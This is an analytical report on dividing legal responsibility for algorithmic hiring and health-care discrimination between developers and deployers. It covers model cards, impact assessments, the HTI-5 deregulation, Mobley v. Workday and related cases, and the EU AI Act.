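World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports that Canada's employment and transport agencies, its veterans' department and its national police had completed impact assessments. Officials had also revised the questions and the scoring several times since 2019. This suggests large public bodies can manage the process. An employer with 60 staff would find it harder, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends a team with expertise in the system, the data, the business process and the people affected.

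### Eight things an assessor needs

Anyone assessing the résumé tool's risk of discrimination would need to answer at least eight questions. The developer and the deployer can each supply part of the answer to most of them.

| Item | What the developer can supply | What the deployer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Its sources, dates and share of each group | Its own hiring records, if the developer trained the model on them |
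| Outcome predicted | What the outcome is and why the developer chose it | Whether it matches what the job requires |
| Error by group | Results on a test sample before sale | Results among its own applicants |
| Cut-off | Results at a range of cut-offs | The cut-off it will use |
| Applicant pool | The make-up of the test sample | Who applies for its jobs |
| Human review | How recruiters should use the scores | How often recruiters overrule them |
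| Complaints | Patterns across customers, if they pass complaints on | Complaints from its own applicants |
| Changes after updates | What changed, and when | Selection rates before and after |

Suppose an employer has 500 male and 500 female applicants, has time to interview about 140 of them, and plans to use a cut-off of 75. With the invented model card, the assessor can predict that the employer will interview about 79 men and 58 women, an impact ratio of 0.73. The assessor can then raise the problem before anybody is rejected.

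Without the model card, the assessor cannot state the error for each group. The employer has no scores of its own yet, so the assessor can only write that the effect on women is unknown. A trial that hides the scores from recruiters could provide the missing data, but it would take time.

If a trial does reveal the ratio of 0.73, the assessor has to recommend a remedy and may again be unable to proceed. Lowering the cut-off to 60 would raise the ratio to 0.84, but the employer would have to interview 460 people. A better model might reduce the disparity without the extra interviews, but normally only the developer can say whether one is likely, because that depends on which outcome the model predicts and where its training data came from. An employer that gets no answer can accept the disparity, pay for the extra interviews or stop using the product.

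Updates can also make a finished assessment out of date. If the developer replaces version 3.2 with version 3.3 in June, an assessment from January describes a version no longer in use. The employer may see its selection rates change months later, but it can review the assessment in time only if the developer tells it about the update.

The developer cannot answer for what recruiters do. Human review can change many outcomes, as it did in a Medicare pilot where AI systems help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the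 records. Someone assessing discrimination would also need to know whether some groups of patients benefited more than others from the clinicians' review, which the figures do not show.

The assessor must also know at which stage of hiring each company measured its results. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that regulations leave it unclear whether the four-fifths rule applies to screening, interviews or final hires. A tool could pass at screening and still contribute to a disparity among the people hired.

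The software industry accepts a broadly similar division. BSA's *AI Developers and Deployers*, an earlier paper from the trade association, supports requiring impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. Developers would document a system's intended purpose and its known limitations and risks, give an overview of the training data, and summarize how they evaluated the system before sale. Deployers would document how they plan to use it, how they inform the people affected and how they monitor the results.

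These lists give the developer a lot of freedom because they apply only "as appropriate" and do not specifically mention the outcome predicted, results by group or changes after updates. A developer could write that it had evaluated the tool for bias and found no major concerns. That might count as a summary, but the assessor in the example still could not predict the ratio of 0.73. A law that relies on deployers' assessments should therefore name the figures that developers must provide.

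### How good the documents are

Developers who write model cards voluntarily tend to omit the parts that matter most for discrimination. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left out the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. A developer can describe training from memory, but it has to carry out an evaluation by group before it can report one.

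The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found a moderate increase in downloads. Good documentation may therefore bring a developer some commercial benefit. But people who download a free model want to know how to run it, and instructions may attract them more than results on how well it works for women or older people.

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) also found a large gap between the original proposal and the cards developers had published. The researchers built software that prompts data scientists to fill in the card while they are still developing the model. This timing is sensible because the people who chose the label and dropped certain features still remember why. A company that leaves the card to its marketing department after release may find that nobody can explain those decisions.

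Both studies are several years old and mainly concern models that developers released for free, without any legal duty to document them. Vendors of hiring software have paying customers who can ask questions, but they also have more reason to withhold bad results. Sharma and Molamohammadi found that independent evidence rarely supports vendors' claims to have reduced bias.

A legal requirement does not guarantee a useful document, as New York City's audits of hiring tools showed. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a model card is only as reliable as its writers, and they doubt that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They suggest combining cards with outside audits. Impact assessments have a similar weakness when the official who wants a system also answers the questions about its risks. Canada's requirement to publish the answers helps, since outsiders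 can at least challenge them.

### Two duties in American health care

In 2025 American health care had both a developer's duty to disclose and a deployer's duty to look for discrimination. The developer's duty came from HTI-1, a rule issued by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health-record software. The rule was meant, among other things, to help clinicians judge whether algorithms were fair and safe. When it announced the rule, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023) said that more than 96% of hospitals used certified software.

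From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis warning or a readmission risk score, had to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic, these included the tool's developer and funder, intended purpose and patients, training data, performance, known risks and monitoring plan. ONC called these requirements an "AI model card". Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the duty applied to tools that developers supplied as part of certified software. A hospital that bought a tool separately might have received none of the source attributes.

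The deployer's duty comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under a 2024 rule, hospitals and other providers must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and then to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. The developer's disclosures made this duty much easier to carry out, because a hospital usually cannot see a tool's inputs for itself.

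The two duties together might still not have caught the algorithm that predicted cost. It did not use race as an input, so a hospital that looked only for tools with such inputs would have missed it, although the general ban on discrimination would still have applied. The developer would have had to disclose how it validated the algorithm, but a hospital committee would still have had to read the disclosure and ask whether cost was a good measure of need.

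The developer's duty is about to end. In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven others. ONC's fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, says one revision would "fully remove" the model-card requirements. The final rule, HTI-5, removed only 14 criteria but kept that revision. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also ended the duty to manage the tools' risks. According to GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, the government published the rule on 28 October 2026, and its main provisions take effect on 28 December.

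In its proposal, ONC argued that nobody had shown model cards to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. In the final rule, ONC added that clinicians rarely opened them while caring for patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, but that figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show how much the model cards cost.

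Most commenters on the model-card change opposed it. Some argued that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and check software, rather than clinicians. This is a good answer to ONC's point about clinicians, because a doctor treating a patient has no time to study a model's training data and could not change the model anyway, while a committee deciding whether to buy the tool can reject it. The number of clinicians who opened the cards is poor evidence of how often committees relied on them, which would be useful to know.

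ONC also argued that the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices and the nondiscrimination rule deal with the safety of algorithms. Nonalgorithmic replies that many decision-support tools fall outside the device review, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal protection for them. ONC has therefore relied on the hospital's duty to justify ending the developer's, although the hospital needs the developer's information to meet its own duty. The hospital's duty was still in place in early November 2026, but the government's retreat from disparate impact makes it uncertain how strictly that duty will be enforced.

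Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require the 31 attributes when they buy a tool and again with each update, to monitor the tool themselves, and to record how often staff override it. A large hospital group can probably insist on getting the attributes. A rural hospital with 25 beds has less bargaining power, and would have to negotiate for a document that the developer previously had to produce for every customer. Developers may share the cards they wrote for 2025 because doing so takes little effort, so the change will probably matter more for new tools and new versions.

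The legal duty may have been less necessary than its supporters thought if developers continue to supply the cards because hospitals ask for them. But if developers stop, hospitals will have less of the information they need to meet their duty to find discriminatory tools.

### Whether trade secrets empty the documents

Vendors often object that detailed documentation would reveal trade secrets to competitors. Critics of documentation duties expect vendors to protect those secrets by leaving out anything valuable, which would make the documents useless.

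Much of what an assessor needs would not help a competitor copy the product. The invented card lists the tool's impact ratio as 0.65 at a cut-off of 85. A competitor could not rebuild the model from that number, but might quote it in an advertisement. Vendors may understandably want to avoid bad publicity, but that is different from protecting a trade secret.

The sample card for Perspective API shows that a developer can provide useful results while keeping its training data confidential. The card describes the data as proprietary and gives only general sources, such as comments on Wikipedia and in the *New York Times*. It still reports how two versions of the model perform on text about different groups, because the testers used a separate, artificial test set. Mitchell and colleagues would let developers withhold proprietary training data, but still want basic figures on the groups it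 contains. HTI-1 also required developers of commercial health software to give their customers information about training data and performance.

Some details are more sensitive. A complete list of the résumé tool's features and their weights might help competitors, and might also help applicants to manipulate their scores. But leaving them out can hide a cause of discrimination, just as the public description of the DNA program FST omitted a step that later proved important. A law could deal with this by giving different readers different levels of detail:

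- The public would see the purpose, the version and the impact ratios.
- Customers would also see the outcome predicted, the make-up of the training and test data, and notices of changes.
- A regulator or an independent auditor bound to secrecy could inspect the features, the code and the model.

The arrangement would let the employer complete its assessment and let someone outside the company verify the developer's figures. Without that check, a developer could publish favourable numbers and use secrecy to stop anyone from disputing them. The arrangement would not tell a rejected applicant exactly why the tool gave a low score.

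### Whether a narrow intended use shifts the blame

A developer can also use a model card to protect itself. Mitchell and colleagues let the developer define a model's intended use as broadly or as narrowly as it likes. The card for Perspective API excludes fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals. The résumé tool's card warns customers not to reject anyone automatically. If an employer does so anyway and women fare worse, the developer can reply that it advised against automatic rejection.

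A developer that tested its tool on office workers cannot fairly be held responsible when an employer ignores clear advice and uses it to hire lorry drivers. Mitchell and colleagues compare the part of the model card that states such limits to the warning labels on food and toys. An employer that reads a specific limit can see that it needs to run its own test, whereas a claim that the tool suits every job would give it false confidence.

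The reply is much weaker when the developer encourages a use that its model card rules out. Suppose the résumé tool has a button that rejects everyone below the cut-off, and the developer's sales staff show customers how many hours it saves. If the developer hosts the tool and 300 of its 400 customers use the button, the developer can see this in its own records. Automatic rejection is an ordinary use of the product, even though the card rules it out.

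A law could prevent this by defining intended use according to a product's design and marketing as well as its documentation. The definition could also cover uses that the developer knows are common. The developer of the résumé tool would then have to either remove the button or test what happens when employers reject applicants automatically and put the results in the model card.

Employers would still have to describe their actual use accurately. If an employer tells the developer that recruiters read every application when they open only those scoring above 75, the developer has no reason to suspect a problem, unless it hosts the tool and can see which applications they open. The employer's impact assessment should therefore record both the use the developer intended and what its own recruiters do. The employer could then compare the two to see which of the developer's test results it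 can no longer rely on.

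## Where courts separate the vendor's model from the customer's settings

When a hiring tool produces a disparity, the employer can blame the model and the developer can blame the employer's settings. The leading American case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal district court in San Francisco. The judge has so far decided which claims may continue and which applicants may join them, and a magistrate judge has decided what evidence Workday must hand over, but no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

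### Why the court treated Workday as a possible agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday pages from 2017 onwards, and that every employer rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it contained too few facts, but let him file another.

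Judge Rita Lin ruled on the second version in July 2024. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Workday argued that the discrimination statutes did not cover it because it only sold software. Lin disagreed, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out her reasoning:

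1. The federal statutes on employment discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agents.
2. A company can be liable as an agent if an employer delegates a traditional employer's function to it, such as rejecting applicants.
3. Mobley plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegate this function to its software, which recommends some applicants and rejects others.
4. He could therefore sue Workday as an employer.

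Lin saw no difference between software doing the work and a person doing it. In an older case she discussed, an appeals court held an outside company liable as the employer's agent. The company had calculated retirement benefits from mortality tables that gave men higher payments. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

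She also asked Workday about a hypothetical developer that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the knowledge of the employers using it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without agency liability, then, it seemed that nobody would be liable.

Lin limited which software vendors count as an employer's agents. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider that delivers the rejections is not an agent either. Workday's tools were different, if Mobley's allegations were true, because they helped decide which applicants went forward.

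Mobley lost on several other points. Lin rejected his theory that Workday was an "employment agency", which under the statutes means a business that finds workers for employers or jobs for workers. Mobley had found the vacancies himself and encountered Workday's software only when he applied. Lin also dismissed his intentional discrimination claims, leaving only disparate impact, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

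The ruling is unlikely to help anyone sue a developer's engineers. Lin distinguished an earlier appeals court decision that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII. That court ruled as it did partly because Congress had exempted even small employers, and the same reasoning would probably protect an individual data scientist.

### Who can join the case

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley's age claim to proceed as a "collective action", which other people can join by opting in. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Under Lin's definition, applicants were denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the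 employer saw the result or the software rejected them automatically.

One of the tools at issue, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and gives a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday said this was not a recommendation and its AI could not reject anyone without the employer's participation. Lin answered that software can take part in a decision without making it alone. She left the parties to work out which ratings below "strong" count as a denied recommendation.

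The definition excludes anyone the software screened only by criteria the employer chose. In that case, Lin wrote, Workday would be no different from the spreadsheet. If the plaintiffs' allegations are true, the two orders together draw the line roughly as follows.

| What happens | Could the software company be the employer's agent? |
|---|---|
| The employer filters applicants by age in a spreadsheet | No |
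| The employer emails the people it has rejected | No |
| The employer writes its own rule, and Workday's platform applies it | No |
| Workday's AI rates an applicant "low", and the employer sees the rating | Yes |
| Workday's AI rejects an applicant automatically | Yes |

The standard for this ruling was low, and the ruling only allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants. Workday had objected that each employer decides whether to turn the features on, and that their effects could differ between employers. Lin thought a common trial could still decide whether the system as a whole disadvantages older applicants, but she left Workday free to show later that there was no single system. Clearinghouse reports that in July 2025 she added applicants whom the software had processed using AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired.

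The case grew again in 2026. New plaintiffs had added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, but the court at first found that they had not explained how the alleged discrimination was connected to California. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, dates the ruling to 6 March and thinks commentators overstated its importance. The plaintiffs amended their complaint to say that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, and Lin let the claims proceed on 22 June.

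In the June ruling, Lin relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision to hold that an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were. The ruling lets an applicant pursue the developer under California law without first proving a case against each employer. In 2024 Lin had dismissed a claim that Workday aided and abetted discrimination, partly because Mobley had not alleged that any particular employer discriminated.

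### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

Mobley's run of rejections was enough to begin a lawsuit, but it would be weak evidence at trial. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that the plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of 100 applications independently had that chance of success, all of them would fail about once in 2,700 times, or about once in 48 times for someone with half the average chance. With so many people applying, some will have long runs of rejections even without discrimination. To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to compare groups of applicants.

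On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions as well. A class usually includes everyone who fits its description, not just those who opt in. The proposed classes allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. The plaintiffs say Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases. Workday denies this and says its tools assess qualifications, while its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

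Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's main arguments:

- Two different companies built the three features at issue, with different training data, and each customer switches them on and configures them.
- For the great majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that Workday's AI ever scored them.
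- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and almost 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it sounds. Most applications end in rejection or silence whatever software an employer uses, so both outcomes would be common whether the features were on or off. It would be more informative to know whether older applicants fared worse, relative to younger ones, where the features were on. The lack of any analysis by age is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs.

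Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins them, applicants could still sue individually, but few could afford the experts needed to show a statistical disparity in a case over one lost job.

### The tests Workday can keep secret

The plaintiffs had asked for Workday's own bias tests and its customers' data on applicants, which could have filled these gaps. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on 29 May 2026. Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* explains her reasons.

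Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests, and Workday said it ran them to get legal advice, not for business purposes. It had not submitted the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday publishes an "AI Fact Sheet" saying that it tests for bias, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege. Accounts of the ruling differ on which tools were tested. Some describe tests of Candidate Skills Match only, while Favro, in *AI Governance*, says the tests also included Spotlight, which measures how well an application matches a job, and Fetch, which suggests people for open jobs.

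A party to a lawsuit has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control", as CDF Labor Law (2026) notes. Workday hosts applicants' data, but its contracts treat the data as confidential and let customers go to court to stop a disclosure. Beeler decided that Workday did not control the data because it had no legal right to obtain it on demand. A year earlier, when considering how to notify older applicants, Lin had thought that Workday could probably get the necessary data because its contracts made an exception for court orders. Beeler held that such an exception did not amount to control.

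The plaintiffs have also subpoenaed Workday's customers, some of which replied that the plaintiffs should ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate. She did order Workday to hand over its reports to the government about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring. The reports could suggest what Workday knew about disparities, but they cover only one employer.

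Both sides of the debate over duties can use these rulings. Supporters of developer-first duties can argue that the developer evidently has test results and that liability alone does not make it disclose them. A statute could require developers to test their tools and send the results to a regulator. Beeler's reasoning suggests that a company would find it much harder to claim privilege for tests it runs to comply with a regulation.

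A supporter of deployer-first duties can reply that employers hold the best evidence, the outcomes for real applicants, and that the developer may have no right to use it even though it sits on the developer's servers. This is a fair objection to a law that required only the developer to monitor outcomes. But the obstacle is a contract, which the parties can change. Favro advises companies to write data-sharing agreements that limit their own control over customers' data in this way. Unless the law requires otherwise, a developer can arrange not to have information that might later count against it.

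The privilege ruling may also discourage useful testing. To keep its test results secret, Workday shared them only with people who needed them for legal advice. That group might not include an engineer who could fix a disparity, as already happens at some lenders. The ruling also lets a developer tell customers that it tests for bias without showing them any of the results.

### A tenant-screening case and a credit-reporting case

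Workday's main argument, that its customers make the decisions, succeeded for another vendor after a trial in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*. A mother had asked her landlord to let her disabled son move in with her. CoreLogic's screening software reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record, and the landlord turned him down. The record was a shoplifting charge that prosecutors had dropped. The mother and a fair-housing group argued that the software discriminated by race and disability.

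The judge refused to dismiss the claim in 2019, but after hearing the evidence, she ruled in July 2023 that CoreLogic was not liable under the Fair Housing Act. The landlord had chosen which kinds of records the software should flag and how far back it should look, and had made the final decision. The plaintiffs appealed the ruling.

CoreLogic's software was closer to the spreadsheet in Judge Lin's example than Workday's tools are alleged to be, because it matched records against categories the landlord had picked. A tool that estimates how well somebody fits a job makes a judgment that the customer has not spelled out. Still, the CoreLogic case is a reason not to read too much into Mobley's early victories, because the judge had to assume at that stage that the software makes decisions, and a trial may show that it does not.

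Eightfold sells software that rates how well applicants match a job. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, two job applicants claim that these ratings are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that regulates companies that gather information about people for lenders, landlords and employers. Their claim does not depend on who made the hiring decision. If they are right, applicants would be entitled to know about the reports, see them and dispute mistakes. Eightfold denies the allegations.

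Under this approach, the developer has its own duties because it compiles and sells the information, even if the employer makes every decision. The plaintiffs don't have to show that one group did worse than another, so they don't need the statistics that Mobley's lawyers have struggled to get. But credit-reporting law is about accuracy and disclosure. A developer could give every applicant a copy of their rating, correct any errors, and still sell a tool that selects far fewer women than men.

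### Three hard cases for the agency test

Lin's test is easy to apply to a spreadsheet or to a tool that rejects people by itself, but many hiring tools fall between the two.

Suppose the developer of the résumé tool sets a default cut-off of 70, and 300 of its 400 customers never change it. The developer could not convincingly call that cut-off a customer setting, because the exception in the 2025 order is for criteria "specifically selected by the employer alone", and these 300 employers did not select the cut-off. Even if an employer raised it to 80, the developer might still be in the case, because the model would still produce the score and, on Lin's definition, the applicant would still have been through the developer's AI.

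It is harder to say whether the developer or the employer is responsible for a default setting that involves no AI, and neither order settles it. The tool might come with a box already ticked that rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. This is as simple as a spreadsheet filter, but the developer chose it. Lin looked at the function an employer delegates, not the technology, so the best test is probably whether the employer knew about the rule and adopted it. A developer could make this clear by leaving the box unticked and recording who ticks it.

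A tool might only rank applicants, with the employer's recruiters always starting at the top. Say an employer gets 400 applications, half of them from women, and its recruiters read the first 20. If six of those are from women, the recruiters read 7% of the men's applications and 3% of the women's, a ratio of 0.43. They haven't formally rejected the other 380 applicants, but they haven't read their applications either. The developer is a plausible agent here because its ranking serves as a first screening.

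If the recruiters ignored the ranking and read all 400 applications, the developer would have a good defence, because its tool would not have affected the outcome. The developer's liability can therefore depend on recruiters' habits, which it does not control and may not know about. New York City's audit law has a similar weakness. Lin's approach is harder to evade, because she thought the court could examine whether the system has a disparate impact without first measuring how much weight each employer gave it.

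The third case is a model that the developer retrains on each employer's past hires. Mobley alleged that a similar Workday feature, Assessment Connector, learns which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer of them. Workday told the court that the feature only connects employers to other companies' AI, and argued that any effect would vary with each employer's workforce. Lin said Workday could try to show later in the case that its software merely carries out employers' preferences.

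That defence should be difficult for the résumé tool's developer to use. An employer that filters a spreadsheet knows what rule it is applying, but an employer using this tool has written no rule against women. The developer chose to train the model on the employer's hiring records, which favoured men. But retraining the model for each employer would make a class action harder, because the model might disadvantage women at one employer and older people at another. The employer would share the blame for supplying the records, and courts would need a way to divide that blame, such as Colorado's rule on relative fault.

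If the résumé tool runs on another company's language model, the employer has delegated its screening to the integrator that sells the tool, so the agency test would reach the integrator fairly easily. But the employer may not even know which language model the integrator uses, so the test would seldom reach the model's developer, even if the model caused the disparity.

The agency test depends on what job the employer handed over, not on who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, so it gives little guidance on who should test the tool in advance. An applicant who can sue the developer can normally sue the employer as well. Lin quoted the Supreme Court's view that employers cannot avoid responsibility by delegating discriminatory programmes to others.

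### What the federal retreat leaves to others

The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). It probably wouldn't do so now. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. That September the EEOC told its staff to close all disparate-impact investigations.

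Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, challenged the instruction in court after the EEOC dropped her case. She had complained that the company's delivery quotas left no time for toilet breaks, which she said was harder on women. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit on 25 November 2025 because she had no standing to make the agency investigate, Maatman and colleagues explain. The judge suggested that she sue Amazon herself.

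The federal position hardened in 2026, when the Justice Department issued an opinion against the EEOC's guidelines and the EEOC planned to rescind them. Title VII is unchanged, so a person who complains to the EEOC can still get a letter giving them the right to sue, but they lose the agency's investigation. The EEOC can demand records from an employer before anyone files a lawsuit, at no cost to the person who complained. A private plaintiff has to hire lawyers, get past a motion to dismiss and then fight over evidence, and the *Mobley* plaintiffs were still doing so more than three years after their case began.

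This makes the federal retreat especially important for hiring software. An agency that could compare many employers' records would be well placed to notice patterns that no single applicant can see. Private lawyers will probably concentrate on large developers such as Workday, whose software serves more than 11,500 organisations, because one case can cover many applicants. A small developer with 20 customers may never be sued, even if its tool works badly.

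State law can fill some of the gap, because federal agencies' priorities do not bind state agencies or courts. The California claims against Workday would survive even if the federal courts eventually accepted the Justice Department's view of Title VII, and a developer there may not be able to avoid liability by blaming the employer. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. An applicant's chances of holding either company responsible now depend a good deal on where the employer and the developer are.

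## How the European Union and Colorado divide duties and fault

Legislatures can divide responsibility between developers and deployers in advance, whereas courts do so after someone has complained. The European Union and Colorado have legislated very differently. The EU's AI Act gives most of the preventive work to developers. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that gave substantial duties to both developers and deployers, then repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027, mostly requires documents and notices, but it also sets out how courts should divide fault when a tool discriminates.

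### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and, among those it allows, regulates "high-risk" systems most heavily. The high-risk list includes software for selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, and pricing life or health insurance. It leaves out software that private landlords use to screen tenants, unless that software assesses creditworthiness. A listed system can be exempt if it performs only a minor task, such as sorting documents by type, but not if it profiles people. The résumé tool profiles people because it evaluates them from their personal data, so it is high-risk.

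The developer, which the Act calls the provider, has four main duties that bear on discrimination.

| Duty | What the résumé tool's developer has to do | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Use data that is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose, and examine it for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination | Regulators, on request |
| Technical documentation | Record the main design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for, and the tests, including those for discriminatory impacts | Regulators, on request |
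| Instructions for use | Explain the tool's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, how people should oversee it and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups | Employers |
| Conformity assessment | Check before sale that the tool meets the Act's requirements, sign a declaration and register the tool in an EU database | The public sees the registration |

Unlike the original model-card format, the Act's technical documentation would have required the manufacturer of the health-care algorithm to record that its model predicted cost, and why. But the Act gives only regulators access to this documentation. An employer gets the instructions for use, which must include results for groups such as women or older applicants only "where appropriate", so the developer has some room to decide whether to include them.

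European data-protection law normally restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and other sensitive characteristics, but the AI Act lets developers process such data when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. The Act does not require employers to collect the data, so a developer may be allowed to test for bias but lack the data to do so.

For hiring software, the developer carries out the conformity assessment itself. The Act requires an outside body to do this only for some other systems, mainly in biometrics. The weakness of internal audits therefore applies here too, although a regulator can later demand the documentation and order the developer to correct or withdraw the tool. A developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

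The Act sets no minimum impact ratio. It requires "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and reduce bias, but does not specify whether a developer must search for a less discriminatory algorithm or how much accuracy it should give up for one. Upstart and its monitor could both have claimed to meet this requirement.

### What the AI Act requires of deployers

An employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight of the tool to trained people with enough authority. It must monitor how the tool works, tell the developer and the regulator about serious risks, and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. Before using such a tool on its own staff, it must inform them and their representatives. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool to make or help make decisions about them, and a rejected applicant can ask it to explain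 what part the tool played.

The Act ties the employer's monitoring to the developer's instructions, so the developer decides much of what its customers have to do. If the instructions require employers to compare selection rates for men and women every three months, the employer should do so. If they require only that recruiters watch for unusual results, an employer could comply without ever calculating an impact ratio.

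Some deployers must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer reports the results to the regulator.

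That list includes a public hospital that uses a screening tool to recruit nurses, but not a private company that uses the same tool to screen applicants for accounting jobs. Under the AI Act, only the hospital has to consider applicants' fundamental rights, even if both employers reject applicants with the same model at the same cut-off. The private company will usually still have to assess the risks under data-protection law, and the AI Act requires it to use the developer's instructions when it does.

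Deployers may rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including the developer's. This saves work, but it risks creating the false confidence that Razis warned about.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

Article 25 of the Act turns another company into the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

1. puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
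2. makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk; or
3. changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that sets the résumé tool's cut-off at 85 would not normally become the provider, because a modification counts as substantial only if the developer did not plan for it in the conformity assessment. A developer that lets customers choose any cut-off has presumably planned for that choice. An employer that retrained the model on its own past hires would be much more likely to become the provider if the developer had not planned for such retraining.

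The third route could surprise many employers. Suppose a company with 60 staff asks a general-purpose chatbot to score applicants from 0 to 100. The chatbot's developer did not build it for hiring, so the company has changed its purpose and takes on the provider's duties. This makes some sense, because the company alone decided to use the chatbot for hiring. But the company knows nothing about the training data and could not carry out a serious conformity assessment.

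The original developer normally has to help the new provider with information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A chatbot's developer could therefore forbid use in hiring in its terms and owe the small company no such help. That company would do better to buy a finished hiring tool from an integrator, which would then be the provider. Companies that train general-purpose models have a separate duty to give integrators documentation about those models.

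A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both provider and deployer under the Act, so it has both sets of duties.

### Why the EU's division favours developer duties

The AI Act follows European product-safety law, which makes a manufacturer check a lift or a toy before selling it. This approach suits problems that exist before sale, such as a badly chosen label or training data that includes few women.

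The Act deals less well with problems that arise in use. It requires training and test data to reflect the setting in which customers will use the system, which partly addresses the portability trap. But it does not require employers to report their selection rates by group at the cut-offs they use, and such reports would reveal any remaining disparity.

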